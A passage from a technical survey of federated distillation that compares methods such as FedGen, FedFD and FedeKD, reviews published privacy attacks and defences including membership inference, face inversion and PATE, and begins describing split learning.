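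For example, suppose a client has only dog images, while the combined data are half dogs and half cats. One model labels every image "dog" and another separates cats from dogs perfectly. They agree on all of the client's data but disagree on half of the combined data. Their disagreement rates on the two datasets differ by 0.5, so this client's difference term is at least 0.5.

The bound shows which quantities matter, but it does not predict accuracy. With 20 clients, 2,250 images per client (as in the CIFAR-10 experiments) and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is at least 24, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take more than 1.28 million images per client.

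The bound also doesn't explain why an ensemble should beat its members. The proof begins by replacing the ensemble's error with the average of the clients' individual errors, which is at least as large. This removes from the bound any benefit from models correcting each other's mistakes. The bound applies only to the ensemble, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the student loses when it learns from the ensemble on a different kind of data.

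### FedGen: replacing the proxy dataset with a generator

FedDF still needs inputs that at least roughly resemble the clients' data. Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021) removed this requirement in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning* with FedGen, which trains a small generator on the server and sends it to the clients.

FedGen treats a network as two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the predictor, which is the last layer, turns the features into class scores. The generator produces features instead of images. This makes it small and cheap to train, and Zhu and colleagues also expected it to reveal less about the clients' data than generated images would. A round has five steps:

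1. The server sends the chosen clients the global model, the generator and an estimate of how common each class is across all clients.
2. Each client draws a batch of its own images. It also draws an equal number of labels from the estimated class mix, and the generator turns each label, together with some random noise, into a feature vector.
3. The client trains its model on the real images as usual, and trains the predictor to assign the right labels to the generated features.
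4. The client uploads its whole model and the number of training images it has used from each class.
5. The server averages the models, updates the class mix and trains the generator.

To train the generator, the server draws a label y, generates a feature vector z for it and feeds z into the predictors of all the uploaded models. The generator's loss is

J(G) = CE( y, softmax( (1/K) Σₖ gₖ(z) ) ),

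where gₖ(z) gives the logits of client k's predictor. Suppose the classes are healthy, pneumonia and fracture, and the label is "fracture". Hospital A has no fractures in its data, and its predictor gives z logits of 0, 1 and −1. Hospital B's gives 0, 0 and 4. The averaged logits are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the probability of a fracture is 0.63 and the loss is 0.46. The server adjusts the generator until its vectors for "fracture" get a higher probability from the group.

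In the next round, hospital A receives these vectors and trains its predictor to label them "fracture". This adds the penalty for confident mistakes that was missing in the truck example for FedMD, and adds it during local training, before the server combines anything.

The generated features enter the network after the feature extractor, so they directly train only the last layer. Hospital A's extractor still never processes a scan of a fracture. The generator also learns whichever vectors the predictors classify as fractures, which may differ from the features of real scans. Zhu and colleagues use a bound similar to FedDF's to argue that extra examples reduce the difference between clients. Their argument assumes that the generated features are close to those of the combined data, which is what the generator is supposed to achieve.

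FedGen sends more private information than FedAvg because each client uploads its class counts along with its parameters. The server can therefore read each client's label distribution directly, without using an attack to infer it.

### FedGen's results

Zhu and colleagues compared FedGen with FedAvg and FedDF on MNIST and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Ten of 20 clients took part in each round. FedDF used unlabelled training images as its proxy data, which is about the best proxy it could have. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

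| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedDF | FedGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 87.70 | 90.02 | 91.30 |
| MNIST | 1 | 93.84 | 93.37 | 95.52 |
| EMNIST | 0.05 | 62.25 | 70.40 | 68.53 |
| EMNIST | 0.1 | 66.21 | 70.94 | 72.15 |
| EMNIST | 10 | 74.83 | 74.36 | 78.43 |

FedGen beat FedAvg in every row and FedDF in all but one. FedDF did better on EMNIST at α = 0.05, the most skewed setting, where real images helped more than generated features. The generator increased the time for each local training step from 48 to 58 milliseconds.

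Zhu and colleagues also tested a version in which clients share only the last layer, which is all the generator needs, and keep their feature extractors private. On MNIST at α = 0.1, it reached 65.4% accuracy, against 58.4% for FedAvg under the same restriction. FedGen reached 93.0% in the same setting when clients shared whole models, so withholding the extractors lowered accuracy by about 28 points.

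*FedZKT* (2021) moves all the work with the generator to the server. Clients train only on their own data, which suits devices with little computing power, and their models can have different architectures.

### Other ways of making a proxy

Most recent systems create their proxy data. Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, 22 use a generative model or a similar technique, 14 use methods such as altering or condensing existing examples, and three combine several methods. Only ten rely on a public dataset alone, as FedMD does.

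The most common tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which 13 studies use. One network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A GAN can produce equal numbers of images for every class, which helps when clients' class mixes are skewed. But GAN training is often unstable, and a GAN trained on private records can memorise some of them.

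Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. They usually produce better images than GANs but take longer to make each one, and only three studies use them.

Deep inversion creates images from a trained model, without a generator or any real data. The server starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels until the model assigns the image to a chosen class. It also adjusts the image to match the averages and variances that the model's batch normalisation layers stored during training. Each image takes many steps, and the results tend to look alike. Only one study in the review uses the method. A server that does this with an uploaded model also extracts some information about the data used to train it.

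Dataset distillation condenses a training set into a few synthetic examples. It optimises the examples directly, rather than training a generator, so that a model trained on them learns as much as possible. It suits one-shot training, in which each client sends a single message and the server does the rest. Averaging parameters works poorly with one round, because the clients' models have drifted far apart by the time the server combines them.

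Freire and colleagues describe one such system, FedSD2C. Each client picks its most informative images, alters and condenses them, and sends the result to the server. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, FedSD2C reached 26.8% accuracy at α = 0.1, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier one-shot method. It sent about 4% as much data as a method that shares parameters. Because the data sent is derived directly from private images, privacy depends on how thoroughly the alteration disguises the originals.

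### Matching features instead of predictions

The teachers' predictions can be misleading whatever the proxy. In *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied teachers with different architectures. (This is not the FedMD paper, despite the similar author names.) They gave clients versions of a ResNet-18 at full, 70% and 40% width. Their baseline was HeteroFL, an earlier method in which the server averages each parameter over the clients whose networks contain it. Adding distillation from averaged logits made training unstable, with accuracy repeatedly rising and falling.

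They attribute this to the networks' internal features. Networks of different widths represent the same image differently, and matching only the final predictions does not reconcile these representations. Their method, FedFD, trains the global model to match the features just before the last layer:

1. The server runs the uploaded models on the proxy images and averages the features of all clients with the same architecture.
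2. For each smaller architecture, the server keeps a projection layer, a matrix that converts the global model's features to the smaller network's size, for example from 512 numbers to 205.
3. The server trains the global model and the projections together, so that the converted features match each group's average.

The columns of each projection matrix are perpendicular and have length one. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that this stops the knowledge from different architectures from conflicting. To keep the columns perpendicular during training, the server trains a matrix W with W = −Wᵀ and computes its exponential, exp(W). The result is always a rotation, because exp(W) · exp(W)ᵀ = exp(W − W) = I. The server then keeps only as many columns as the smaller network has features.

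This comparison alone would suggest that features are generally the better choice. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods with a ResNet-18 on every client in *FedCD*, a later paper with the same first author. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent from both papers. "Averaging only" means HeteroFL for mixed widths and FedAvg for identical networks.

| Method | Mixed, α = 10 | Mixed, α = 1 | Mixed, α = 0.1 | Identical, α = 10 | Identical, α = 1 | Identical, α = 0.1 |
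|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | 88.45 | 87.53 | 78.02 | 94.63 | 92.75 | 80.59 |
| FedDF | 86.69 | 85.70 | 78.47 | 95.88 | 94.38 | 86.46 |
| FedGen | 87.34 | 86.81 | 79.22 | 95.11 | 93.02 | 84.79 |
| FedFD | 90.06 | 89.64 | 82.74 | 94.65 | 93.92 | 86.21 |

With mixed widths, FedFD was ahead throughout, while FedDF and FedGen were less accurate than averaging alone at α = 10 and α = 1. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, however, both beat averaging or roughly matched it. With identical networks, FedDF was slightly ahead of FedFD on CIFAR-10, and the two were almost level on CIFAR-100. FedGen's advantage over FedDF on handwriting disappeared on photographs, where FedDF was ahead in eight of the nine settings that Li, Su and colleagues tried with identical networks.

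They conclude that it is often impossible to predict whether features or logits will work better. Combining the two does not reliably help. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, distillation from logits alone reached 86.5%, and a simple combination with features reached 85.0%. FedCD first merges features from several layers and summarises them as a mixture of bell curves, which makes them easier to balance against the logits. It reached 89.2%. FedFD and FedCD both use a proxy dataset and require clients to upload their models, so neither changes what the server can access.

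### FedeKD: giving doubtful predictions less weight

The methods so far use every prediction or feature from the group at full strength. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, reduce the influence of predictions that look unreliable. Each client has a large private model that never leaves it and a small model that it shares. FedeKD needs no proxy dataset, because the distillation happens on each client's own data:

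1. The client trains the small model to imitate the private one.
2. The client uploads the small model, and the server averages the small models of all clients and sends the average back.
3. The client trains its private model on its own labels and, at the same time, to match the averaged small model, with a different weight for each example.

The weight depends on how strongly the two models disagree. Let p be the private model's probabilities for an example, q the averaged small model's, and H the entropy, which is high when a prediction is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues define the energy of the example as

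E = ½ (KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)) / (H(p) + H(q)).

The energy is high when the private model and the small model confidently disagree. If the private model gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the small model gives 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the energy is 3.1. If both are unsure, with the private model giving 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and the small model giving 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the energy is 0.01.

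The client then subtracts the batch's mean energy from each example's energy, divides by the standard deviation and converts the result Ẽ into a weight, w = 1 / (1 + exp(Ẽ)). In a batch of four examples, if the contradiction has an energy of 3.1 and the other three have energies close to zero, the contradiction gets a weight of 0.15 and the others about 0.64.

These weights are only relative to other examples in the same batch. If the averaged small model is wrong about every example in a batch, the weights still average about one half, and the private model is still trained on the wrong predictions.

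Nguyen and colleagues tested FedeKD with six clients, using held-out examples from each client's own data. They measured negative transfer, the accuracy a client loses by collaborating instead of training alone. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, clients lost an average of 55 points under FedAvg, 0.5 under FedType, an earlier method with the same two-model design, and 0.3 under FedeKD. FedeKD also protected the worst-affected clients better than either method. On a set of retinal scans at α = 0.5, the worst-affected client lost 55 points under FedAvg, 11 under FedType and 2.6 under FedeKD.

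But FedeKD's clients were also slightly less accurate than clients training alone in 11 of the 12 classification settings. The filter prevented nearly all the harm from collaboration but produced no benefit. On two tasks of grading eye disease on a numerical scale, the average error fell in five of six settings, but by less than the variation between runs.

It was hard for collaboration to help in this test, because training lasted only five rounds and a client with mostly one or two classes can do well on its own data by learning only those. FedDF's experiments instead tested a single global model on all the classes, and a model trained by one such client alone would do badly on that test.

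### Fifty-one positive results

All 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed report gains over parameter averaging. The gains tend to grow as the clients' data become more different, from 1–3% at α = 1 to 8–30% at α = 0.1 or below, as one would expect if distillation corrects client drift. These results are good evidence that distillation can beat averaging on skewed data, at least in the settings that researchers choose.

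The 51 successes in a row are much weaker evidence that distillation usually helps. If one in ten methods failed, and journals published failures as readily as successes, the chance of such a run would be about 0.5%. Either failures are very rare or researchers seldom publish them.

The experiments above suggest the second. They contain several failures, nearly all of methods that the researchers were comparing with their own. FedDF beat FedAvg in every setting of Lin and colleagues' main comparison, but trailed it by less than half a point in four of the 11 settings that Zhu and colleagues tried. With mixed network widths, it fell almost two points behind averaging. The failure that Lin and colleagues did report occurred in a test of design choices, when they used plain gradient descent on the server.

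FedeKD beat FedAvg by 55 points on CIFAR-10, but its clients did no better than if they had trained alone. A hospital deciding whether to join a federation needs to know how the shared model compares with its own, not just with FedAvg.

Other gaps make the results hard to check or explain:

- **Proxy quality.** 43 studies claim that a better proxy leads to better accuracy, but only 14 of the 51 (27%) support this with correlations or with experiments that remove or change part of the method. Only eight deal explicitly with proxy data unlike the clients' own.
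- **Communication.** 38 studies claim to save communication, but only nine (18%) report how many bytes they send. Most of the detailed analyses count rounds, and a method that halves the rounds while doubling the size of each message saves nothing.
- **Reproducibility.** Eleven studies (22%) release their code. None releases its full synthetic proxy, so anyone repeating an experiment has to generate new data and cannot tell whether a different result comes from the method or the proxy.

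The experiments are also small. Two-thirds of the studies are aimed at large cross-device federations, but the median study has ten clients and only five have more than 50. Li, Su and colleagues found that FedDF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01 fell from 81.7% with 50 clients to 75.1% with 100. FedAvg fell by a similar amount, from 75.7% to 68.6%, so FedDF kept its lead. On CIFAR-100, FedDF's lead shrank from about nine points to less than five.

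## What a server can infer from shared predictions

In FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, the server never receives a client's records or parameters, only its predictions, which are a few numbers for each public image. The usual argument that this is safe, as Freire and colleagues put it, is that soft predictions are a "lossy one-way function" of the private data, so nobody can recover the data from them. About 30 of the 51 studies they reviewed base their privacy claims on this kind of reasoning and give no formal guarantee.

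### Predictions contain less than gradients

Part of the argument is sound. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, prove that a gradient contains at least as much information about an input as the network's output for that input. The last layer of a network computes y = h(Az + b) from a list of features z. If L is the loss, the gradients for output i satisfy

∂L/∂Aᵢ = (∂L/∂bᵢ) · zᵀ.

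Anyone who has the gradients for the weights and the bias can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get the features z. For example, if the bias gradient is −0.5 and the gradients for three weights are −1, −0.25 and 0, the features are 2, 0.5 and 0. The output y depends on the input only through z, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the gradients do.

The proof ranks the two messages but does not limit what the smaller one contains. It also compares a gradient and an output for the same private input, whereas FedMD's clients send outputs for public inputs. Those outputs depend on the private records only through what the model has learned from them. Only attacks on real systems can show how much the outputs reveal about those records.

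### Reconstructing faces from predictions on other faces

Takahashi and colleagues attacked models that recognise people, with one class per person. The clients' private data were clear photographs of 200 target people. The public dataset held clear photographs of other people and imperfect ones of the targets. The targets were younger in the LAG dataset, wore masks added by software in LFW, and were blurred in FaceScrub. The attacker therefore starts with a lot of information, since it holds an imperfect photograph of every target and, in FedMD, a label for that photograph.

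The attack, paired-logits inversion, exploits a confidence gap. The server trains its own model on the public dataset. That model has met a target only in a mask, while the client's model has also met the target without one. Shown a clear photograph of the target, the client's model would be confident and the server's model unsure. The server has no such photograph, but it can work out what the two models would predict for one:

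1. For each clear public photograph x of a non-target person, the server collects the client's probabilities, which the protocol delivers anyway, and computes its own model's probabilities.
2. It trains an inversion network G to turn each pair of probability vectors back into the photograph, by minimising the distance between G's output and x.
3. It calculates the pair of vectors that best fits a clear photograph of the target. The client's vector should put everything on the target. The server's should favour the target but stay as undecided as possible.
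4. It feeds this pair into G, which produces a face.

In step 3, the server maximises the sum of both models' probabilities for the target plus *a* times the entropy of its own model's vector. At the solution, the target's probability in the server's vector is e^(1/*a*) / (*J* − 1 + e^(1/*a*)), where *J* is the number of people. With *a* = 5 and 1,000 people, that is 0.12%, against 0.10% for each other person.

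Takahashi and colleagues also give the attacker a prior, an estimate of the target's face made by a generator that removes masks, ages faces or sharpens blurred ones. The inversion network's reconstruction has to stay fairly close to this estimate. With ten clients, the server reconstructs one face per client and keeps the one that is least noisy and least like the rest, because the client with the target's photographs tends to yield a distinctive face.

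An attack succeeded if its reconstruction looked more like the target's average private photograph than like any other person's average photograph. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with ten clients. The last column shows results for an attack on the gradients in FedAvg. That attack uses no public photographs but requires knowing how many people each client's data cover.

| Public photographs of the targets | FedMD | DS-FL | FedMD, earlier attack | FedAvg, gradient attack |
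|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred (FaceScrub) | 74.5 | 62.5 | 7.0 | 95.0 |
| Younger (LAG) | 63.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Masked (LFW) | 79.0 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 85.5 |

The earlier attack inverts the client's predictions without comparing them with a server model, and it tended to return the masked or younger face. DS-FL was more resistant on two datasets, probably because its public photographs have no labels. With a single client, the success rates against FedMD were 94.0%, 60.0% and 99.5%.

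These rates overstate how much the predictions revealed. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the private photographs, the prior images alone averaged 0.92 for the masked faces and 0.86 for the blurred ones, while the attack's reconstructions scored 0.48 and 0.56. The server therefore already had a closer likeness from its public photographs than the attack produced. The attack did add details that the public photographs hid, such as a beard under a mask. Switching off the prior barely changed the success rates (70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5%), so the attack does not need it, but the models had still trained on the altered photographs.

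Takahashi and colleagues also point out that the attack recovers a representative image of a class, not an exact photograph. This still harms privacy in face recognition, because each class is a person. In a tumour classifier, the same attack would return a typical tumour rather than a particular patient's scan.

### Estimating a client's class mix

Shi and colleagues examined whether predictions in any classification task could reveal the share of each class in a client's data or whether that data contains a given record.

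The class mix shows in a model's lean towards its common classes. To measure the lean, the server picks public samples that are evenly spread over the classes and averages one client's probabilities over all of them:

p̂ = (1/|D|) Σₓ softmax(z(x)).

Suppose a clinic's model sees one healthy scan, one pneumonia and one fracture, and gives these probabilities:

| Scan | Healthy | Pneumonia | Fracture |
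|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Pneumonia | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

If the shared examples are split evenly among three classes, a perfect classifier's predictions would average one third for each class. When a clinic's predictions average higher for healthy scans and lower for fractures, the server can infer that most of the clinic's own scans are healthy and few show fractures. The attack relies on the same prediction errors that degrade the consensus in FedMD, so a client whose predictions reveal its class proportions also misleads the other clients.

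Against DS-FL on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the estimated class mixes had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.10 from the true mixes, compared with 0.66 for randomly generated mixes. At α = 0.1, the divergences were 0.11 and 1.93. At α = 10, they were 0.01 and 0.42, but random mixes are a weak baseline at that setting. Guessing that all classes were equally common would give a divergence of about 0.05, because each client's data are spread almost evenly across classes.

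FedMD leaked a little less than DS-FL when the public images came from CIFAR-10 (a divergence of 0.17 at α = 1), because its clients first train on the labelled public data, which weakens the lean. With CIFAR-100 as the public data, the difference almost vanished. Longer local training increased the leakage, since it fits the model more tightly to the client's records. When DS-FL's clients went from two local passes per round to six, the divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

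### Testing whether a record was used

To run the membership test, the server must already have the record and its label. It adds the record to the public samples and collects the clients' predictions. Shi and colleagues still count such a server as honest-but-curious, because these protocols let it choose the samples.

High confidence on a record is only weak evidence that the client trained on it, because some images are easy for every model. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Shi and colleagues adapted, compares the client's model with reference models that have not trained on the record. It converts the probability p that each model gives the right class into a score, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to the reference models' scores. Suppose the reference scores average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the client's model gives the right class a probability of 99%,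 for a score of 4.6. Only about 0.5% of the curve lies above that score, so the client probably trained on the record.

The difficulty is finding good reference models, since the server does not know what the client's data look like. Shi and colleagues tried two solutions:

- **Co-op LiRA** uses the other clients' models. The server first estimates every client's class mix and keeps only those clients whose mix is close to the target client's. This costs no extra training, but it needs clients with similar data.
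- **Distillation-based LiRA** makes its own reference models. The server trains 32 students to imitate the client's predictions on random subsets of the public data, leaving out the record in question. The students behave like the client's model on most images, but they don't pick up its extra confidence on the records it has memorised.

The table shows the share of members that distillation-based LiRA identified while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 1% of members. All figures are for CIFAR-10 in the first round.

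| α | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.94% | 35.76% | 32.69% |
| 1 | 17.62% | 29.28% | 23.83% |
| 0.1 | 9.74% | 12.89% | 7.20% |

At a rate of 35.76%, the share of flagged records that are members of the training data depends on the proportion of members on the server's list. If half the records on the list were members, 97% of those the server flagged would be members. If the list had 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were members, the server would correctly flag 358 members and wrongly flag 990 other records.

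The test gets weaker as the data become more unequal. If a client's data are mostly cats, its model classifies every cat with high confidence, whether or not it trained on that picture, so the test has trouble telling which cat pictures were in the training data. This only partly protects a clinic that treats a single disease, because each successful test still reveals a diagnosis.

The results also depend on how much the models overfit. On Fashion-MNIST, where clients training alone reached 78.8% accuracy, the test against DS-FL found only 1.85% of members at α = 10. On CIFAR-10, the test became less successful over later rounds before levelling off, as exchanging predictions made the clients' models fit their own data less closely.

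A wary client could refuse to score records that are in its own training data. It would have to withhold some other predictions too, because otherwise the gaps would reveal which records were members. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around a refusal at α = 10. The server can train a copy of the client's model and query the copy, or it can ask for predictions on slightly altered versions of the record. Refusing reduced the leakage considerably but did not eliminate it. The two attacks found 4.53% and 4.23% of members, respectively, compared with 20% to 22% for co-op LiRA when clients answered everything.

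Shi and colleagues compare figures from different papers and conclude that federated distillation leaks less than FedAvg-style training, though still enough to matter. On CIFAR-10, an attack on shared updates estimated class mixes with a divergence of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for their own attack on federated distillation. In membership inference on CIFAR-100, a server that saw parameters reached 92.1% accuracy, while clients attacking other clients in federated distillation reached 67% to 75%. This comparison is weak evidence because the attackers differ as well as the systems. The face experiments are better evidence for the same ranking because Takahashi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same three datasets.

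### Copying a client's model

The server can also use the predictions to build a working copy of a client's private model. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, trained a network to match one client's predictions on the public data, averaged over the latest rounds with more weight on the most recent. Averaging the current round with the previous three gave the best copies.

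With photographs of house numbers as the clients' private images and unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures as the public images, the client's model reached 53.57% accuracy and the copy 53.78%. When the public images came from the same dataset as the private ones, the figures were 71.11% and 71.25%. Unrelated public data thus lowered the copy's accuracy only by lowering the client's own. Using different architectures did not stop the attack either.

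The two models may disagree on some images even if they are equally accurate, and Shi and colleagues' distillation-based test depends on such disagreement about the memorised records. But a copy matters to a company whose model is its main asset, and the server can use it to run attacks that need a model's parameters.

### Membership traces survive distillation

Distillation might filter out traces of individual records, because the student never sees the teacher's training data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this outside federated learning in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They trained a teacher on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and a student on the teacher's predictions for 14,725 others, after removing near-duplicates.

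No attack on the student can beat the best possible attack on the teacher, because the student is computed from the teacher's outputs. Membership tests were weaker on average after distillation, but for 5% of the teacher's CIFAR-10 images, the test's accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points. For the same share of records in two tabular datasets, it fell by less than five and less than four points. Distillation may therefore make the average patient safer while leaving an unusual one almost as exposed as before.

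Jagielski and colleagues traced the leak to predictions on other images. In one case, they used predictions on ten other images to infer whether the teacher's data had included a photograph of a red parrot, and were right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten showed birds. The rest showed objects with similar red colours, to which a teacher trained on the parrot assigned a slightly higher probability of "bird". A server in FedMD receives this kind of evidence, so removing a sensitive record from the public samples does not remove its traces from the predictions on the other samples. The indirect test required training 4,000 models for comparison and worked well on only some records.

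Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 helped somewhat, reducing the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% by a factor of about four. DS-FL's sharpening also uses a temperature of 0.1, but the server applies it after receiving each client's predictions, so it may protect clients from one another, though not from the server.

Distillation did little to protect the data the student trained on. This is relevant to FedeKD, where clients train a small model on their own private records and then upload it.

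### Hiding one client's predictions among the others

Every server attack above reads the predictions of a single client. Secure aggregation removes that opportunity by letting the server learn only the combined result. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SVAFD*, designed a version for federated distillation:

1. Each client splits its predictions into encoded shares and sends one to every other client. A few shares on their own mean nothing.
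2. Each client combines the shares it has received into one partial result, using agreed weights, and sends it to the server.
3. The server decodes the partial results into the group's prediction and supplies a proof that the aggregation took place as agreed.

The encoding, called Lagrange coding, tolerates D clients dropping out and T clients pooling their shares as long as D + d(K + T − 1) + 1 ≤ N. Here N is the number of clients, K is the number of slices each client cuts its data into, and d is the degree of the function they compute, which is 1 for a weighted sum. Ten clients that cut their predictions into two slices could tolerate four dropouts and four colluders. Wen and colleagues allow for a malicious server that returns false results or colludes with clients, and the clients use the proofs to check its work.

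Secure aggregation hides each client's messages from the server but not the combined prediction. That prediction still depends on every client's records, and "Students Parrot Their Teachers" (Jagielski et al.) shows how a trace of them can persist in it. With only three or four hospitals, the server can also infer a good deal about each one from the average.

### Adding noise

Wan and colleagues tried to make copying harder with a defence called FedLP. Each round, the client adds a single random number to the score of one class on all the public samples, choosing the class for which this would most disturb the training of a copy. On the house-number task, FedLP reduced the copy's accuracy to about 61%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the client's own model by 12.1 points to about 59%, so the copy was still at least as good as the original. FedLP did better than noise spread over all the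 scores, which lowered accuracy by about eight points more on a handwriting task for the same protection. But in all these tests noise made the shared knowledge worse for both clients and attacker, and FedLP gives no bound on what one record can reveal.

Differential privacy provides such a bound. Neural networks are usually trained with differential privacy through DP-SGD, which limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum before every training step. Shi and colleagues had DS-FL clients train this way on CIFAR-10 at α = 10, then ran both attacks in the second round. The noise multiplier sets how much noise the clients add, and the membership column gives the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate.

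| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Membership | Class-mix divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

In the last row, the membership test was nearly useless, but so was the model, which had lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. And ε = 231 gives no meaningful guarantee, since it allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰. The smallest amount of noise stopped most of the tested attack, although its formal guarantee was even weaker. A hospital could reasonably use light noise as a practical obstacle, but it could not tell patients that it had limited what anyone can learn about them. Even light noise lowers accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, clients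 training alone without noise reached 54.59% accuracy at this α, more than the federated clients reached at any noise level.

The noisy estimates in the last column were no better than guessing an even class mix, which would score about 0.05 here, so they don't show that the class mix still leaks. The result might differ at a lower α. Differential privacy for single records is not designed to hide a class mix, because one record hardly changes it.

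### PATE: a noisy vote among teachers

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) builds a privacy guarantee into distillation. In its method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a data holder splits its records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on labels for public inputs, and the data holder releases only a student trained on those labels.

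The result of a plain vote can depend on one record. Suppose five teacher models classify a scan, and three vote for pneumonia and two for fracture. If removing one patient's record switches one vote from pneumonia to fracture, fracture wins. An attacker who knew the other four votes would learn from the outcome whether that patient was in the data.

PATE therefore adds random noise to each count before picking the winner:

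label = argmaxⱼ ( nⱼ + Lap(1/γ) ).

Here nⱼ is the number of votes for class j, and Lap(1/γ) is a random draw from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose spread is 1/γ. A smaller γ means more noise and a stricter guarantee. With γ = 0.05, the five teachers' vote comes out as pneumonia 51.3% of the time, or 48.7% if one teacher switches its vote, so the outcome reveals almost nothing about any one patient.

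Papernot and colleagues prove that each such answer is (2γ, 0)-differentially private, so ε = 0.1 for γ = 0.05. The proof relies only on the fact that each record belongs to one teacher, so changing a record can move at most one vote from one class to another. The guarantee therefore holds however the teachers work, even if one record changes a teacher completely.

FedMD's averaging of predictions is not differentially private at any finite ε. The averaging adds no randomness, so if adding one record changes the average at all, the new average is certain with the record and impossible without it. FedMD's raw logits also have no fixed range, so there is no limit on how far one client can move the average.

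In the five-teacher vote, the noise that stopped the leak also made the answer unreliable. PATE becomes useful when there are many teachers. If 250 teachers split 200 to 50, the same noise reverses the result only about 0.13% of the time. Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on MNIST. The teachers' average accuracy was 83.86%, and the accuracy of their noisy vote was 93.18%.

Each label the teachers provide adds to the privacy loss, so the student is trained on only a few labels and uses a GAN to learn the rest from unlabelled public data. For 100 labels on MNIST, a general formula for adding up the losses gives ε = 5.80. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 2.04 by observing that near-unanimous votes add very little privacy loss, since one teacher could hardly have changed the result. Once the student is trained, people can query it as often as they like, or even inspect its parameters,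 without increasing the loss.

| Dataset | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

On the easy digits, the guarantee lowered accuracy by about one point. On house numbers, the student needed far more answers and the guarantee was weak, at ε = 8.19. The ε values depend slightly on the private data, so Papernot and colleagues say a data holder should add noise to them before publishing.

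Papernot and colleagues expected the method to suit data that are already divided between organisations. If each teacher is a hospital, the guarantee covers the hospital's whole dataset, because the proof allows any change to one teacher. But with too few hospitals, the noise often changes the result. With ten teachers and γ = 0.05, even a unanimous vote between two classes comes out wrong 38% of the time, and the median study in Freire and colleagues' review has ten clients. Heterogeneous data would also shrink the majorities, since teachers that have never seen a truck would label it as something else. If the server counts the real votes and adds the noise, the guarantee holds against everyone except the server. To protect against the server as well, the clients can add the noise themselves and use secure aggregation.

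*Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a student model on synthetic data with noisy labels. Its experiments include a version with five clients, in which the server holds the clients' models. The noise therefore limits what can be inferred from the released student, but not what the server can learn.

### Formal guarantees are rare

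Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, four (8%) use formal differential privacy, and one of these sets no overall limit on the privacy loss. Another adds noise to the data before training a generator, and its precision fell only from 98.65% to 97.94%. The stated privacy budgets range from ε = 0.5 to ε = 10, but the studies do not consistently report δ or how privacy losses add up over rounds. Without knowing whether a budget covers one round or the whole training, a reader cannot tell how strong the guarantee is.

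## The first split learning protocol

FedAvg, FedMD and FedDF all require each client to train a complete network, which may be more than a small clinic's computers can handle. In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed dividing the network between a data holder, called Alice, and a server with far more computing power, called Bob. They required that Alice not share her raw data, that Bob control the network's architecture, and that Bob keep some of the parameters needed to make predictions.

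### One training step

Alice holds the layers up to the cut layer and Bob holds the rest. Both start from random parameters and repeat the following steps for each batch:

1. Alice runs the batch through her layers and sends Bob the cut layer's outputs, the smashed data, together with the labels.
2. Bob runs the smashed data through his layers and computes the loss from the predictions and the labels.
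3. Bob works backwards through his layers. He computes how the loss changes with each of his parameters and with each number in the smashed data.
4. Bob updates his parameters and sends Alice the gradient for the smashed data.
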